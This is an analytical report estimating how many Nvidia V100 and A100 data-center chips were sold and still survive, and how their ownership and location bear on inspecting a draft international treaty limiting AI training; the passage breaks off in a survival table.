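# Who Holds the World's Remaining V100 and A100 Chips, and Could a State Gather Them?

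## The two chips, and why their owners matter to an arms-control inspector

The V100 and the A100 are graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designed for data centers. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for video games. Researchers later found that they suit artificial intelligence, because training an AI model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers and a GPU can do thousands of multiplications at once. The V100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2017 until the A100 replaced it in 2020, and the H100 replaced the A100 in 2022. Most frontier AI work now runs on newer chips, but large numbers of A100s and some V100s still run in commercial clouds, Chinese companies, public laboratories, universities and ordinary firms, and nobody keeps a complete register of them.

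That gap would matter to governments that agreed to limit AI training. Their inspectors would need to know how many chips exist, where they are and who can switch them on. A state that joined such an agreement might also try to requisition, rent or quietly gather the old chips within its borders. The difficulty would depend a good deal on how many holders the chips had.

### What Nvidia sold

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, unveiled the V100 on May 10, 2017 (Feldman, 2017, *NVIDIA Raises Performance Bar with Volta GPU*). It came with 16 or 32 gigabytes (GB) of fast memory, and the amount of memory limits how large a model one chip can hold. NVIDIA (2019) gives its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the usual measure for AI work, as 112, 125 or 130 trillion operations per second, depending on the version. People normally use 125 trillion in comparisons, which is the figure for the version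 for large servers.

The A100 followed three years later, and on May 14, 2020, NVIDIA (2020) announced that it was in full production and shipping to customers. It has 40 or 80 GB of memory and a peak 16-bit speed of 312 trillion operations per second, two and a half times that of the V100. The data sheet from NVIDIA (2021) also lists 624 trillion "with sparsity", which applies only when the chip can skip zeros in the model. Comparing one chip's speed without sparsity to another's speed with it introduces an error of a factor of two.

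Both chips come in two physical forms. One is a card that slots into an ordinary server, alone or with several others. The other is a module, which Nvidia calls SXM, that shares a board with other modules and exchanges data with them much faster than cards can through their slots. Nvidia offered server makers boards with four, eight or sixteen A100s (NVIDIA, 2020) and sold a complete eight-chip server of its own, the DGX A100. A technician can pull out a card and carry it away in a box. Modules normally travel with their server, so the natural unit for counting them is a heavy machine with eight chips inside.

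### The H100-equivalent

Researchers count old and new chips together by converting them to H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of operations by that of one H100. The result can depend on how many bits, or binary digits, the counted operations use for each number. An 8-bit format can express 256 different numbers and a 16-bit format 65,536. Shorter numbers are less exact, but recent chips can process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones. The server version of the H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, both without sparsity.

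Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the world's supply of AI computing, compares chips by their 8-bit speed, and falls back on 16-bit speed for a chip that has no 8-bit mode. For the A100 the choice makes no difference:

- 16-bit: 312 ÷ 989 = 0.32
- 8-bit: 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.32

For the V100 it matters a great deal. The chip's tensor cores, the circuits that do the bulk of AI arithmetic, handle only 16-bit numbers, according to slides from ALCF (2021), the supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Lockwood (2025), in *NVIDIA V100*, lists 8-bit support only on the chip's slower general-purpose units. There are then two possible answers:

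- 16-bit against 16-bit: 125 ÷ 989 = 0.13
- Epoch AI's rule, which sets the V100's 16-bit speed against the H100's 8-bit speed: 125 ÷ 1,979 = 0.06

The higher figure compares the chips on the same arithmetic, and the lower one compares each chip at its fastest. Both methods are defensible, but a laboratory with 20,000 V100s holds about 2,500 H100-equivalents by the first and about 1,260 by the second, so two honest declarations of the same machines could differ by a factor of two.

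The unit also leaves out how well each chip suits different kinds of work. The ALCF slides compare nine scientific programs, in fields such as molecular dynamics and geoscience, and the A100 ran them only 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast as the V100. A laboratory doing such work therefore has more reason to keep its V100s than the AI figures suggest. For AI training, the unit overstates the A100's value relative to the H100. The A100's 8-bit mode handles only whole numbers, which seldom suit training, while the H100 has an 8-bit format for fractional numbers, which suits it better. An H100 training in that format has the peak speed of about six A100s, not three.

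### Owner, possessor and user

The installed base is the chips that still work and sit in a machine, whether busy or idle. It is smaller than the number Nvidia sold. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of a chip at three to six years, so sales from 2017 or 2020 are a poor guide to how many chips are still installed.

A chip can have a different owner, possessor and user. The owner holds legal title, the possessor keeps the machine in a building it controls, and the user runs programs on it. Suppose a GPU cloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, buys 100 servers with eight A100s each. It leases space, power and cooling for them from a data-center landlord and rents the servers to a drug company in another country. The cloud company owns the 800 chips, the landlord possesses them and the drug company uses them. Company accounts would list the chips under the cloud company,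 a search of buildings would find them at the landlord's data center, and a survey of scientists about their equipment would count them under the drug company. Adding the three results together would give 2,400 chips instead of 800.

Arrangements can be more complicated than this. OpenAI has relied mainly on computing from Microsoft, Oracle and the GPU cloud CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft in turn obtains some capacity from smaller clouds and rents it to its own customers. Developers or outside investors may own a share of the machines, and lenders may hold them as collateral. Customers can also share a single chip. An A100 can be split into as many as seven isolated parts, so one eight-chip server could serve 56 customers at once.

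Epoch AI informally attributes chips to the company that controls them. When an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company and estimates the developer's use in a separate dataset. This suits a study of which companies command the most computing, but it is less useful to a government. A state can most easily take or inspect chips on its own territory, and the ownership figures do not show which country the chips are in.

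### Why an agreement would have to find old chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for limiting AI training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. For comparison, they estimate that training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

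To enforce limits like these, inspectors have to know where the chips are. This looks manageable for new chips because only a few factories make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) suggests that inspectors could follow each chip from fabrication through packaging to a monitored building. But V100s and A100s left the factory years ago, so inspectors can't track them this way. Most existing chips would come under control through a baseline declaration, the statement of holdings that a state makes when it joins the agreement. Inspectors would then have to look for any chips the declaration left out.

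Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even if new production soon dwarfs the old stock, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This holds under their own ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. If a training run achieves half of the chips' peak speed, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic, 1,000 A100s would reach that ceiling in about 74 days. But Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, that would prohibit only runs above 10²⁷ operations. The same 1,000 chips would need about 200 years to reach that number. Small holdings of old chips are therefore a serious concern only if the agreement sets a low ceiling.

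This could change over time, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, which is one reason they also want to restrict research. If the trend continued, a given stock of A100s would become more useful for forbidden work as it aged, until the chips wore out.

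Under their draft, large data centers could stay where they are, in private hands, with monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft does not require governments to take ownership of the chips or the facilities. Ownership matters mainly because governments need to know whom to ask for information. Within 120 days each state would have to submit a register of its larger clusters, with location, chip type, quantity, network connections and, where available, serial numbers. The owner probably has the invoices and serial numbers, the landlord can provide access to the building, and the user may be the only one who can explain what the chips have been used for.

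Scher and colleagues also propose to check declarations against manufacturers' and distributors' sales records for "the previous few years". Those records would miss many V100s unless governments went back much further. They also list the first buyer, who may have sold the machine since. Inspectors would have to track more than the chips in use, because under the draft, broken, surplus and retired chips count as working chips until officials certify their destruction.

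### Two yardsticks in old chips

Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. They chose the figure partly because few private individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They define the unit by 16-bit speed, and an H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold is 15,824 trillion. It takes 51 A100s to exceed it.

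A cluster also counts if its chips have more memory in total than 16 H100s (1,280 GB). This condition is easy to miss because the draft elsewhere restates the rule in terms of computing alone. Old chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of any version of the V100 or A100 passes the memory threshold before the computing threshold.

| Chip | Chips needed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents | Chips needed to exceed 1,280 GB | Chips needed for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
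|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | 51 | 17 | about 32,000 |
| A100, 40 GB | 51 | 33 | about 32,000 |
| V100, 32 GB | 127 | 41 | about 79,000 |
| V100, 16 GB | 127 | 81 | about 79,000 |

Three eight-chip servers with 80 GB A100s would therefore need monitoring, whereas the speed test alone would allow six without it. Many university departments could have enough chips to need monitoring.

The definition also depends on where the chips are and how they connect, not on who owns them. Scher and colleagues give the example of three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building, which would count as a covered cluster. If three tenants of a data center each own one of those servers, no tenant owns enough chips to cross the threshold, but the three servers together still cross it. The landlord may be the only party able to know this. A reporting duty on owners alone would miss this case, so a careful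 drafter would put one on landlords too.

The last column of the table uses a much larger threshold, 10,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the size above which satellite images reliably reveal a data center. A site of that size would need about 32,000 A100s, or some 4,000 eight-chip servers. At half of peak speed, it could perform 10²⁴ operations in a little over two days. The draft agreement would cover holdings from a few dozen A100s upward, and satellites might well miss those with fewer than 32,000. To find them, inspectors would have to rely heavily on paper records and on people who know where the machines are.

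## Sales estimates from Nvidia's accounts: how many chips were made

Nvidia does not publish how many V100s or A100s it sold. It does publish its revenue every quarter, and outside researchers work backwards from the money to the chips:

units sold = compute revenue × the chip's share of that revenue ÷ the chip's average price

Only the first input comes from Nvidia's accounts. The company splits its data-center revenue into compute and networking (the cables and switches that join chips together). The compute figure is slightly too broad for counting chips because it includes some software and rented computing, so Epoch AI treats 95 to 99% of it as hardware. Epoch AI estimates the chip's share and price from what Nvidia's executives tell investors and from prices that journalists and analysts have reported.

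The method counts chips sold rather than chips made, so it leaves out any that Nvidia still held in stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer. That customer may be a company that assembles servers for someone else, so a chip can be counted before it reaches its final buyer. This delay no longer matters for chips as old as the A100, since nearly all of them must have reached a final buyer years ago.

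### The A100 in fiscal 2023

Nvidia's fiscal 2023 ran from the end of January 2022 to the end of January 2023. Fiscal 2023 is the best year for a worked example because the A100 was Nvidia's main AI chip for most of it.

Data-center revenue that year was $15.0 billion, of which compute was $11.3 billion. Epoch AI uses a price range of $10,000 to $15,000 per chip. The news channel CNBC put the price of an A100 at about $10,000 in 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at $10,000 or more, and the *Financial Times* gave about $10,000 for the A800, the version for China. The DGX A100 server went on sale in 2020 at $199,000, or almost $25,000 for each of its eight chips, but that price includes the rest of the server and doesn't reflect bulk discounts. Epoch AI sets the top of its range at $15,000 because some of Nvidia's compute revenue comes from server parts, which raises its revenue per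 chip.

The A100's share of revenue is harder to pin down. Nvidia does not report it, so Epoch AI estimates it quarter by quarter. Its published unit counts imply an average of about 79% for the year. The sum then runs:

- revenue from A100s: $11.3 billion × 0.79 = $8.9 billion
- average price: about $12,250, the geometric mean of $10,000 and $15,000
- A100s sold: $8.9 billion ÷ $12,250 = about 730,000

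The answer moves a good deal with the inputs:

| A100 share of compute revenue | At $10,000 per chip | At $12,250 | At $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 791,000 | 646,000 | 527,000 |
| 79% | 893,000 | 729,000 | 595,000 |
| 90% | 1,017,000 | 830,000 | 678,000 |

The estimate depends most on price. Using the bottom of the price range instead of the top raises the number of chips by 50%, while raising the share from 70% to 90% raises it by 29%. Revenue adds little uncertainty because Nvidia reports it, and only the small allowance for software and rentals is in doubt.

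An earlier, simpler estimate by Epoch AI treated every AI chip that Nvidia sold in 2022 as an A100. It counted 70 to 83% of the $15.0 billion as chip revenue and used the same range of prices, which gives 700,000 to 1.25 million A100s, with a middle value near 940,000. Most of the difference from 730,000 comes from the H100s and A800s that this estimate counted as A100s.

### Epoch AI's quarterly counts

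The downloadable data from Epoch AI apply the full method to each quarter and convert the results to calendar quarters. These are its median estimates:

| Quarter | A100s sold | A800s sold |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2022 (from January 31) | 148,000 | – |
| April–June 2022 | 226,000 | – |
| July–September 2022 | 215,000 | – |
| October–December 2022 | 113,000 | 28,000 |
| January–March 2023 | 59,000 | 29,000 |
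| April–June 2023 | 64,000 | 26,000 |
| July–September 2023 | 55,000 | 28,000 |
| October–December 2023 | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| Total, from unrounded figures | 896,000 | 121,000 |

The table lists 702,000 A100s up to the end of December 2022. Adding a few weeks of January 2023 makes this match the 730,000 in the worked example. This is no evidence that either number is right, because the 79% share comes from these same counts.

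The two columns add up to 1.02 million chips, or about 320,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. The low ends of the quarterly intervals add up to 780,000 A100s and A800s, and the high ends to 1.32 million. The errors in different quarters are probably not independent, because Epoch AI uses one range of prices for all eight, so a wrong A100 price would affect every quarter. If the errors were independent, some would cancel out, and adding up the ends would exaggerate the uncertainty.

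The series includes no A100 sales after 2023. Nvidia had said by September 2023 that sales of the A100 generation were at the "tail end", so later sales were probably small.

### Testing the method

Epoch AI's estimates for newer chips can be checked against figures disclosed by Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its close relative the H200) and 3 million chips of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Epoch AI had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% too low. That is good accuracy for estimates made from revenue and press reports.

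But the Hopper comparison is only a partial test of the method, because Epoch AI chose its prices partly in light of Huang's disclosure. Huang also said that the 4 million chips had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, Epoch AI's own estimate of about $126 billion in Hopper revenue would mean 5 million chips, a quarter too many. Epoch AI used higher prices for 2024 and 2025, both because of the disclosure and because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. An error of 15 to 25% seems a fairer guide to the method's own accuracy, and the error could be larger for the A100, whose prices are less well documented.

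Nvidia has not disclosed a figure for the A100 to check against, and other analysts' counts offer limited help, as an H100 example shows. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion* reports that the research firm Omdia counted 500,000 H100s sold in a single quarter of 2023. Nvidia's data-center revenue shows that the quarter was August to October. Epoch AI's counts for the nearest calendar quarters work out at roughly 310,000 for those three months, so Omdia's figure is about 60% higher. PC Gamer found it plausible because 500,000 chips at $20,000 to $40,000 each would bring in $10 billion to $20 billion, and Nvidia reported $14.5 billion. But that revenue includes networking, and only about $12 billion of it would have been compute. Even if all of that had come from H100s, their average price would have been below $24,000, while Epoch AI puts the price that year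 at $27,000 to $35,000. Omdia's count therefore looks too high, unless its "H100s" include other chips or large buyers paid much less than the reported prices.

### The cheaper chips that count as zero

In 2022 Nvidia also sold several less powerful data-center chips, such as the T4, A10, A30 and A40, mostly for running trained AI models and for graphics. For simplicity, Epoch AI assumes that no such chips were sold, and it names the L40 of 2023 as the main chip affected.

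This has little effect on an estimate of the world's total computing power, but it could inflate the number of A100s. At Epoch AI's prices, the A100s, A800s and H100s it counts for fiscal 2023 account for about 98% of Nvidia's compute revenue. That leaves almost nothing for cheaper chips, though Nvidia certainly sold some. If cheaper chips brought in 10% of compute revenue and Epoch AI attributed all of it to A100s, its A100 count is about 90,000 too high. At 20%, the excess would be about 180,000, a quarter of the A100s it counts for that year.

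A calculation by The Next Platform, a trade publication, is some evidence that the cheaper chips were not negligible. It put the average price of all Nvidia data-center GPUs at just under $9,200. If that average held in 2022, many of the chips must have cost less than an A100, for which Epoch AI's lowest price is $10,000. But the average doesn't show how much revenue those chips brought in, because a large number of $2,500 chips would lower it sharply while adding little to sales.

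### The missing years before 2022

Epoch AI's sales data for Nvidia begin in 2022. Epoch AI explains that information is scarcer for earlier years, and that sales have grown so fast that the last two years make up most of the world's computing power anyway. These are good reasons to leave out old chips when measuring the whole stock, but the omission is a serious gap when counting old chips. The data omit more than a year and a half of A100 sales, from May 2020 to January 2022, and practically every V100.

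An older series from Epoch AI does go back to 2017, and it uses a different method. Epoch AI first took its list of known AI computing sites and estimated what their chips had cost. Those sites explained only about 20% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, so it scaled the chips up to match the rest, on the assumption that the unknown sites had bought the same mixture as the known ones. Finally it subtracted the chips that would have failed by each date. The series gives total computing speed for each generation, which converts into chips as follows:

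- V100 generation, at its peak in 2021: 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second ÷ 125 trillion = about 880,000 V100s
- A100 generation, at the end of 2021: 2.2 × 10²⁰ ÷ 312 trillion = about 705,000 A100s
- A100 generation, at its peak in 2024: 8.9 × 10²⁰ ÷ 312 trillion = about 2.85 million A100s

The last figure implies that the number of working A100s rose by more than 2.1 million after the end of 2021, but Epoch AI's newer data show only 1.02 million sold in 2022 and 2023, including A800s. Much of the gap comes from price, because the older method assumed that a chip's price falls by 30% each year after launch. The older series grows by the equivalent of 1.67 million A100s in 2022. If 80% of that year's data-center revenue came from these chips, they would have cost only about $7,200 each. The newer range of $10,000 to $15,000 fits the reported prices better, so the newer count deserves more weight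 for those years. The older series may also count some chips twice, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because a second-hand chip can appear at a new site after its old site has dropped off the list or gone unrecorded.

Its figures for the early years are also rough. They include the equivalent of about 10,000 V100s in use in the first quarter of 2017, before Nvidia had unveiled the chip.

### A new estimate for 2017 to 2021

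Nvidia's annual reports allow a second attempt. The estimate that follows is original, and neither Nvidia nor Epoch AI is responsible for it. The reports give these figures for data-center revenue:

| Fiscal year | Period | Data-center revenue | Compute part, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | February 2017–January 2018 | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 2019 | February 2018–January 2019 | $2.9 billion | $2.9 billion |
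| 2020 | February 2019–January 2020 | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2021 | February 2020–January 2021 | $6.7 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 2022 | February 2021–January 2022 | $10.6 billion | $8.0 billion |

The last column counts all revenue as compute through fiscal 2020. Nvidia completed its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in April 2020, and from then on the table uses 75%, which was compute's share of revenue in fiscal 2023. Fiscal 2022 ends the day before Epoch AI's newer series begins, so the table's figures can be added to that series without a gap or overlap.

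The V100's share of compute revenue and its price have to be guesses. The V100 could not have earned all the compute revenue of fiscal 2018 to 2020, because Nvidia was still selling its predecessor, the P100, in 2017 and released the cheaper T4 in 2018. A share of 45 to 75% seems reasonable. In fiscal 2021, as the A100 replaced it, the V100 might have had 20 to 40%. These shares give V100 revenue of $4.5 billion to $7.9 billion. At $7,000 to $12,000 per chip, a range somewhat below the A100's, Nvidia would have sold between 0.4 and 1.1 million V100s. The midpoints of these assumptions give about 0.7 million.

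If the A100's share was 30 to 50% in fiscal 2021 and 60 to 80% in fiscal 2022, which allows for sales of cheaper chips, its revenue was $6.3 billion to $8.9 billion. At Epoch AI's prices, Nvidia sold 0.4 to 0.9 million A100s before the newer series begins, with a middle value of about 0.6 million.

The older Epoch AI series, with about 880,000 V100s and 705,000 A100s, falls inside both ranges. This agreement offers only mild support because both sets of estimates start from the same revenue. If large customers paid much less per chip than outsiders think, both would be too low. Nvidia's shipping records could settle the question, and a government with authority over the company would do better to ask for them than to refine these estimates.

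### How many Nvidia ever sold

The A100 total combines the new estimate for the years before 2022 with Epoch AI's counts for 2022 and 2023. Its lower end allows for the possibility that cheaper chips brought in as much as 20% of compute revenue in fiscal 2023. The A100 row includes the A800.

| Chip | Units ever sold | Middle value | H100-equivalents, by 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's rule |
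|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 0.4–1.1 million | 0.7 million | 50,000–140,000 | 25,000–70,000 |
| A100 | 1.0–2.2 million | 1.5 million | 320,000–690,000 | 320,000–690,000 |
| Both | 1.4–3.3 million | 2.2 million | 370,000–830,000 | 340,000–760,000 |

The A100s account for most of the computing power under either method, so the choice of how to rate a V100 makes little difference to the total. The older series' peak of 2.85 million A100s lies outside the range. It would be believable only if the average A100 had sold for about $7,000 in its later years, and the reported prices suggest the average was higher.

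These numbers are large in absolute terms. A thousand A100s could reach the training ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty within months, and 1.5 million A100s would make 1,500 groups of that size.

V100s and A100s make up a small and shrinking share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were probably in operation. All the V100s and A100s ever sold make up 2 to 4% of the 20 million sold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice the highest estimate for both old chips together. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since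 2024. Sales in 2025 were over 10 million H100-equivalents, so at that rate 2026 would add about 25 million and bring the world total to some 45 million. The old chips' share would then be between 1 and 2%, even if every one of them still worked.

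## Failure studies and retirement records: how many chips survive

Nvidia sold between 1.4 and 3.3 million V100s and A100s, and some of them are now scrap. A chip can leave service because it breaks, because its owner retires it, or because new software stops supporting it. Only breakage means the chip no longer works. An owner may shred a retired chip, but may also sell it or store it in working order, and a chip without software support can run old programs for years. People who say that AI chips last two, six or nine years are often referring to different events.

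### How often the chips break

The best record for the A100 comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, followed its 448 A100s for 895 days, from October 2022 to March 2025. The machine logged 14,821 serious errors in that time, or one every 1.4 hours. Staff replaced four A100s, all because they would not start up. That gives a yearly loss rate:

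- time observed: 448 chips × 895 days ÷ 365 = about 1,100 chip-years
- replacements: 4 ÷ 1,100 = 0.36% a year

Because four is a small number, the true rate on Delta could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9% a year (95% interval). The same researchers tracked 608 H100s for 146 days, and staff replaced two, a rate of 0.8% a year. That interval runs from 0.1 to 3%, so it's unclear whether the H100s break more often.

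Each A100 averaged 33 serious errors, but fewer than one in a hundred chips needed replacing, because most of the errors were kinds that a reset or a server restart usually clears. About 60% were faults in looking up memory addresses, which a bug in a user's program can cause. Another 26% happened when a small helper processor on the chip stopped responding, and 13% were faults in the links between chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes one case in which the helper processor stalled, the user's job failed, and the server was down for 23 hours before it returned to service.

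The A100 can also replace a bad row of memory cells with one of up to 512 spare rows at its next reset. Delta's A100s had 34 memory errors that they could not correct on the spot, and a spare row was available each time.

Errors do much more harm to jobs than to chips. A large training run uses hundreds of chips in step, so a fault in one can stop them all. In their slides, Bauer, Bode and colleagues cite Meta's language model OPT-175B, which trained on 992 A100s and lost 18 of its 54 days to errors. That lost time is a poor measure of how fast A100s fail permanently, because a restarted job can use almost all the same chips.

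Delta's rate may be on the low side. The 895 days exclude an earlier testing phase, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff also replaced hardware. The earlier paper by Cui and colleagues includes testing and covers 848 chips, a mixture of A100s and the cheaper A40s. Six of them had uncorrectable memory errors and four had failures in swapping rows, mostly during testing, and the researchers think staff probably replaced these chips. Even if all ten were different chips, the loss would be 1.2%, mostly at the start of the machine's life. Delta's A100s are also water-cooled to about 40°C on average and busy only half the time, whereas a commercial cloud may run its chips harder and in warmer air. Even if A100s elsewhere broke ten times as often as Delta's, about 4% a year, more than 80% would still work after five years.

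The largest study of V100 failures, *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024), covers Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It examined the records of 27,756 V100s from January 2020 to May 2022, about 66,000 chip-years. It counted double-bit errors, in which two bits flip in the same small unit of memory. The chip can detect such an error but can't correct it, and the job always stops. There were 295 of these errors, on only 112 chips. Thirty-three chips had more than one, and Oak Ridge decommissioned 11 of those 33.

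Eleven chips in 66,000 chip-years is a loss of about 0.02% a year. This is a minimum, because it counts only chips that had one kind of memory fault more than once. If Oak Ridge had removed all 112 chips, the rate would have been 0.17%. Faults elsewhere in the chip or its power supply would raise either figure.

Summit's logs also show that a raw error count can mislead. They contain 35,791 failures to take a bad page of memory out of use, and one chip produced 73% of them during a single job. Oles and colleagues concluded that the program kept returning to the same bad page.

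Neither machine showed a clear rise in errors as its chips aged, although Oles and colleagues found that heavily used V100s were more prone to memory faults. But the V100s were only about four years old when their study ended, and Delta's A100s were little more than three. V100s are now six to nine years old, and the two studies can't rule out a sharp rise in failures at that age.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes a much higher loss rate, with 30% of computing hardware failing each year. The figure comes from Titan, Summit's predecessor at Oak Ridge, whose 18,688 older Nvidia GPUs lasted 2.8 years on average. Titan is a poor guide to later chips because its GPUs went through three rounds of rework, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards, according to *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. The rate also looks too high for Titan itself. That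 study covers more than 100,000 chip-years, so a 30% annual failure rate would mean over 30,000 failures in a machine with fewer than 19,000 GPUs. The 2.8-year average may include chips that still worked when Oak Ridge removed them or shut down the machine.

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reported an even more pessimistic claim, that data-center GPUs last one to two years under normal cloud use and three at most. The claim came from an investor's account of remarks by an unnamed specialist at Google's parent company, and the outlet could not verify it. With an average life of three years, Delta's A100s would have needed about 370 replacements, but they needed only four.

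### What happens to chips that still work

Most old supercomputers close because a better one has arrived. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in ITPro's *The long goodnight* that a modern supercomputer typically lasts five years because processors, networks and cooling improve rapidly. When a machine closes, all its chips leave service within days, whatever their condition.

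Summit held 27,648 V100s by the usual count, slightly fewer than in the failure study. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Oak Ridge National Laboratory to retire Summit supercomputer in November 2024*, Oak Ridge planned to shut it down at the start of 2024 but kept it running for almost another year because staff thought scientists could still use it. It ran until November 15, 2024, and *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report* (Abraham, Abston and colleagues, 2025) gives early 2025 as the expected start of its removal. A laboratory would probably not extend a machine's life if its chips were failing in large numbers, so the extra year is some evidence that V100s hold up well to the age of six.

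It is less clear what happened to Summit's V100s. Abraham and colleagues record that Oak Ridge shredded 42,000 storage drives in 2024, but this does not show that Summit's GPUs were destroyed. More than 32,000 drives came from Alpine, the separate system that stored Summit's data, according to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024). The laboratory destroyed them to protect its users' data, a reason that applies much less to GPUs, whose working memory empties when the power goes off. Titan is a closer precedent. A recycling company took it apart by hand and shredded the GPUs to recover gold and other precious metals, according to Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Big Iron Afterlife* (2020).

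Sierra's fate is better documented. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California used the machine for nuclear weapons work and shut it down in October 2025. The laboratory lists 4,320 computing servers with four V100s each, or 17,280 chips. Sierra's replacement, El Capitan, was already running next door and is about 19 times as fast while using roughly three times the power. Because Sierra had handled classified data, staff had its system boards and processors shredded and its flash memory ground to powder, according to SlashGear's *One Of The US' Most Powerful Supercomputers Is No Longer Operating*, which cites *Wired*. The V100s sat on those boards, so they were almost certainly shredded too.

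Summit and Sierra together had about 45,000 V100s, or roughly 6% of the middle estimate of V100 sales. Scrapping at national laboratories is weak evidence of what happened to the other 94%, because a weapons laboratory has good reason to destroy everything, while a company closing an ordinary data center has good reason to sell whatever still works.

A cloud company that retires a service doesn't necessarily retire the chips behind it. Microsoft's Azure cloud stopped renting out V100s in September 2025, but Microsoft could have kept the servers for its own work, sold them or scrapped them. An inspector who checked only which chips a cloud company offers for rent could miss a large number that it still holds.

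Nvidia has also dropped the V100's generation from CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its GPUs, starting with version 13 in August 2025. That version still supports the A100. The V100 still runs under version 12, but using it will gradually get harder as new AI software starts to require version 13 and Nvidia stops fixing faults in version 12. This will push commercial owners to retire their V100s, since customers want current software. It would be less of an obstacle to a government that wanted to train a model secretly, because its engineers could keep using a set of older programs that work.

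### The dispute over useful life

The argument over how long AI chips last became a financial one in late 2025, when the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of overstating their profits. Park (2026), in the Korean article *Six-Year-Old Nvidia A100 Earns Money Until 2029*, explains the reasoning. Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, so a $300,000 server reduces annual profit by $50,000 if the company assumes a six-year life, but by $100,000 if it assumes three. Burry estimated that AI servers have an economic life of two to three years, not the five to six in company accounts, and that the companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

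People who argue that GPUs stay useful for longer now point mainly to the A100. In August 2026 the GPU cloud CoreWeave announced a new contract for A100 capacity that runs to 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, dismissed the idea that GPUs are worthless after three years and said that old ones were earning very good returns. Owners typically move old GPUs from training new models to running finished ones, which needs less speed. Jensen Huang, who has an obvious interest in the matter, argued that improvements to CUDA keep making old chips more useful, though that argument no longer applies to the V100.

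The evidence so far on the A100 is against Burry, since a chip with an economic life of two or three years would not still be rented in its seventh year. But a single contract shows only that some A100s remain worth renting, and Park attributes the continued use of old chips partly to a shortage of computing. If supply caught up with demand, owners might decide to use the space and electricity for new chips, and many A100s could leave service within a year or two.

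Burry's two to three years is the time before newer chips make an old one a poor investment, and the operators' five to six is the period over which they write off its cost. Neither is an estimate of when chips break, and a fully written-off A100 calculates as fast as it did when it was new. The dispute matters to a count of chips mainly because it affects who holds them. If Burry were right, large clouds would pass chips on early to scrap dealers or to smaller, less visible owners. If the operators are right, chips stay longer in large data centers, where a government can find them more easily.

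A cloud company retires a chip when its electricity and space cost more than the chip earns. A state that has agreed to limit AI training, and has no lawful way to train a large model on new chips, might run old ones at a heavy loss.

### How many are left at the end of 2026

The studies and records allow a rough estimate of survivors. The method reduces the number sold by a fixed percentage for each year of the chips' average age:

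survivors = chips sold × (1 − yearly loss)^average age

The sales estimates imply an average age of about 7.8 years for V100s at the end of 2026 and about 4.8 years for A100s. Three loss rates cover the plausible range:

- 1% a year stands for breakage alone. It is nearly three times the rate on Delta and just above the top of the interval around it.
- 5% a year adds moderate scrapping by owners, or a much higher rate of breakage.
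- 15% a year corresponds to an average life of about six years, the top of Epoch AI's range for a typical chip. It assumes that owners retire chips on roughly the schedule in their accounts, and that nobody puts them back to use.

| Chip | Sold | Left at 1% loss a year | Left at 5% | Left at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, low sales | 400,000 | 370,000 | 270,000 | 110,000 |
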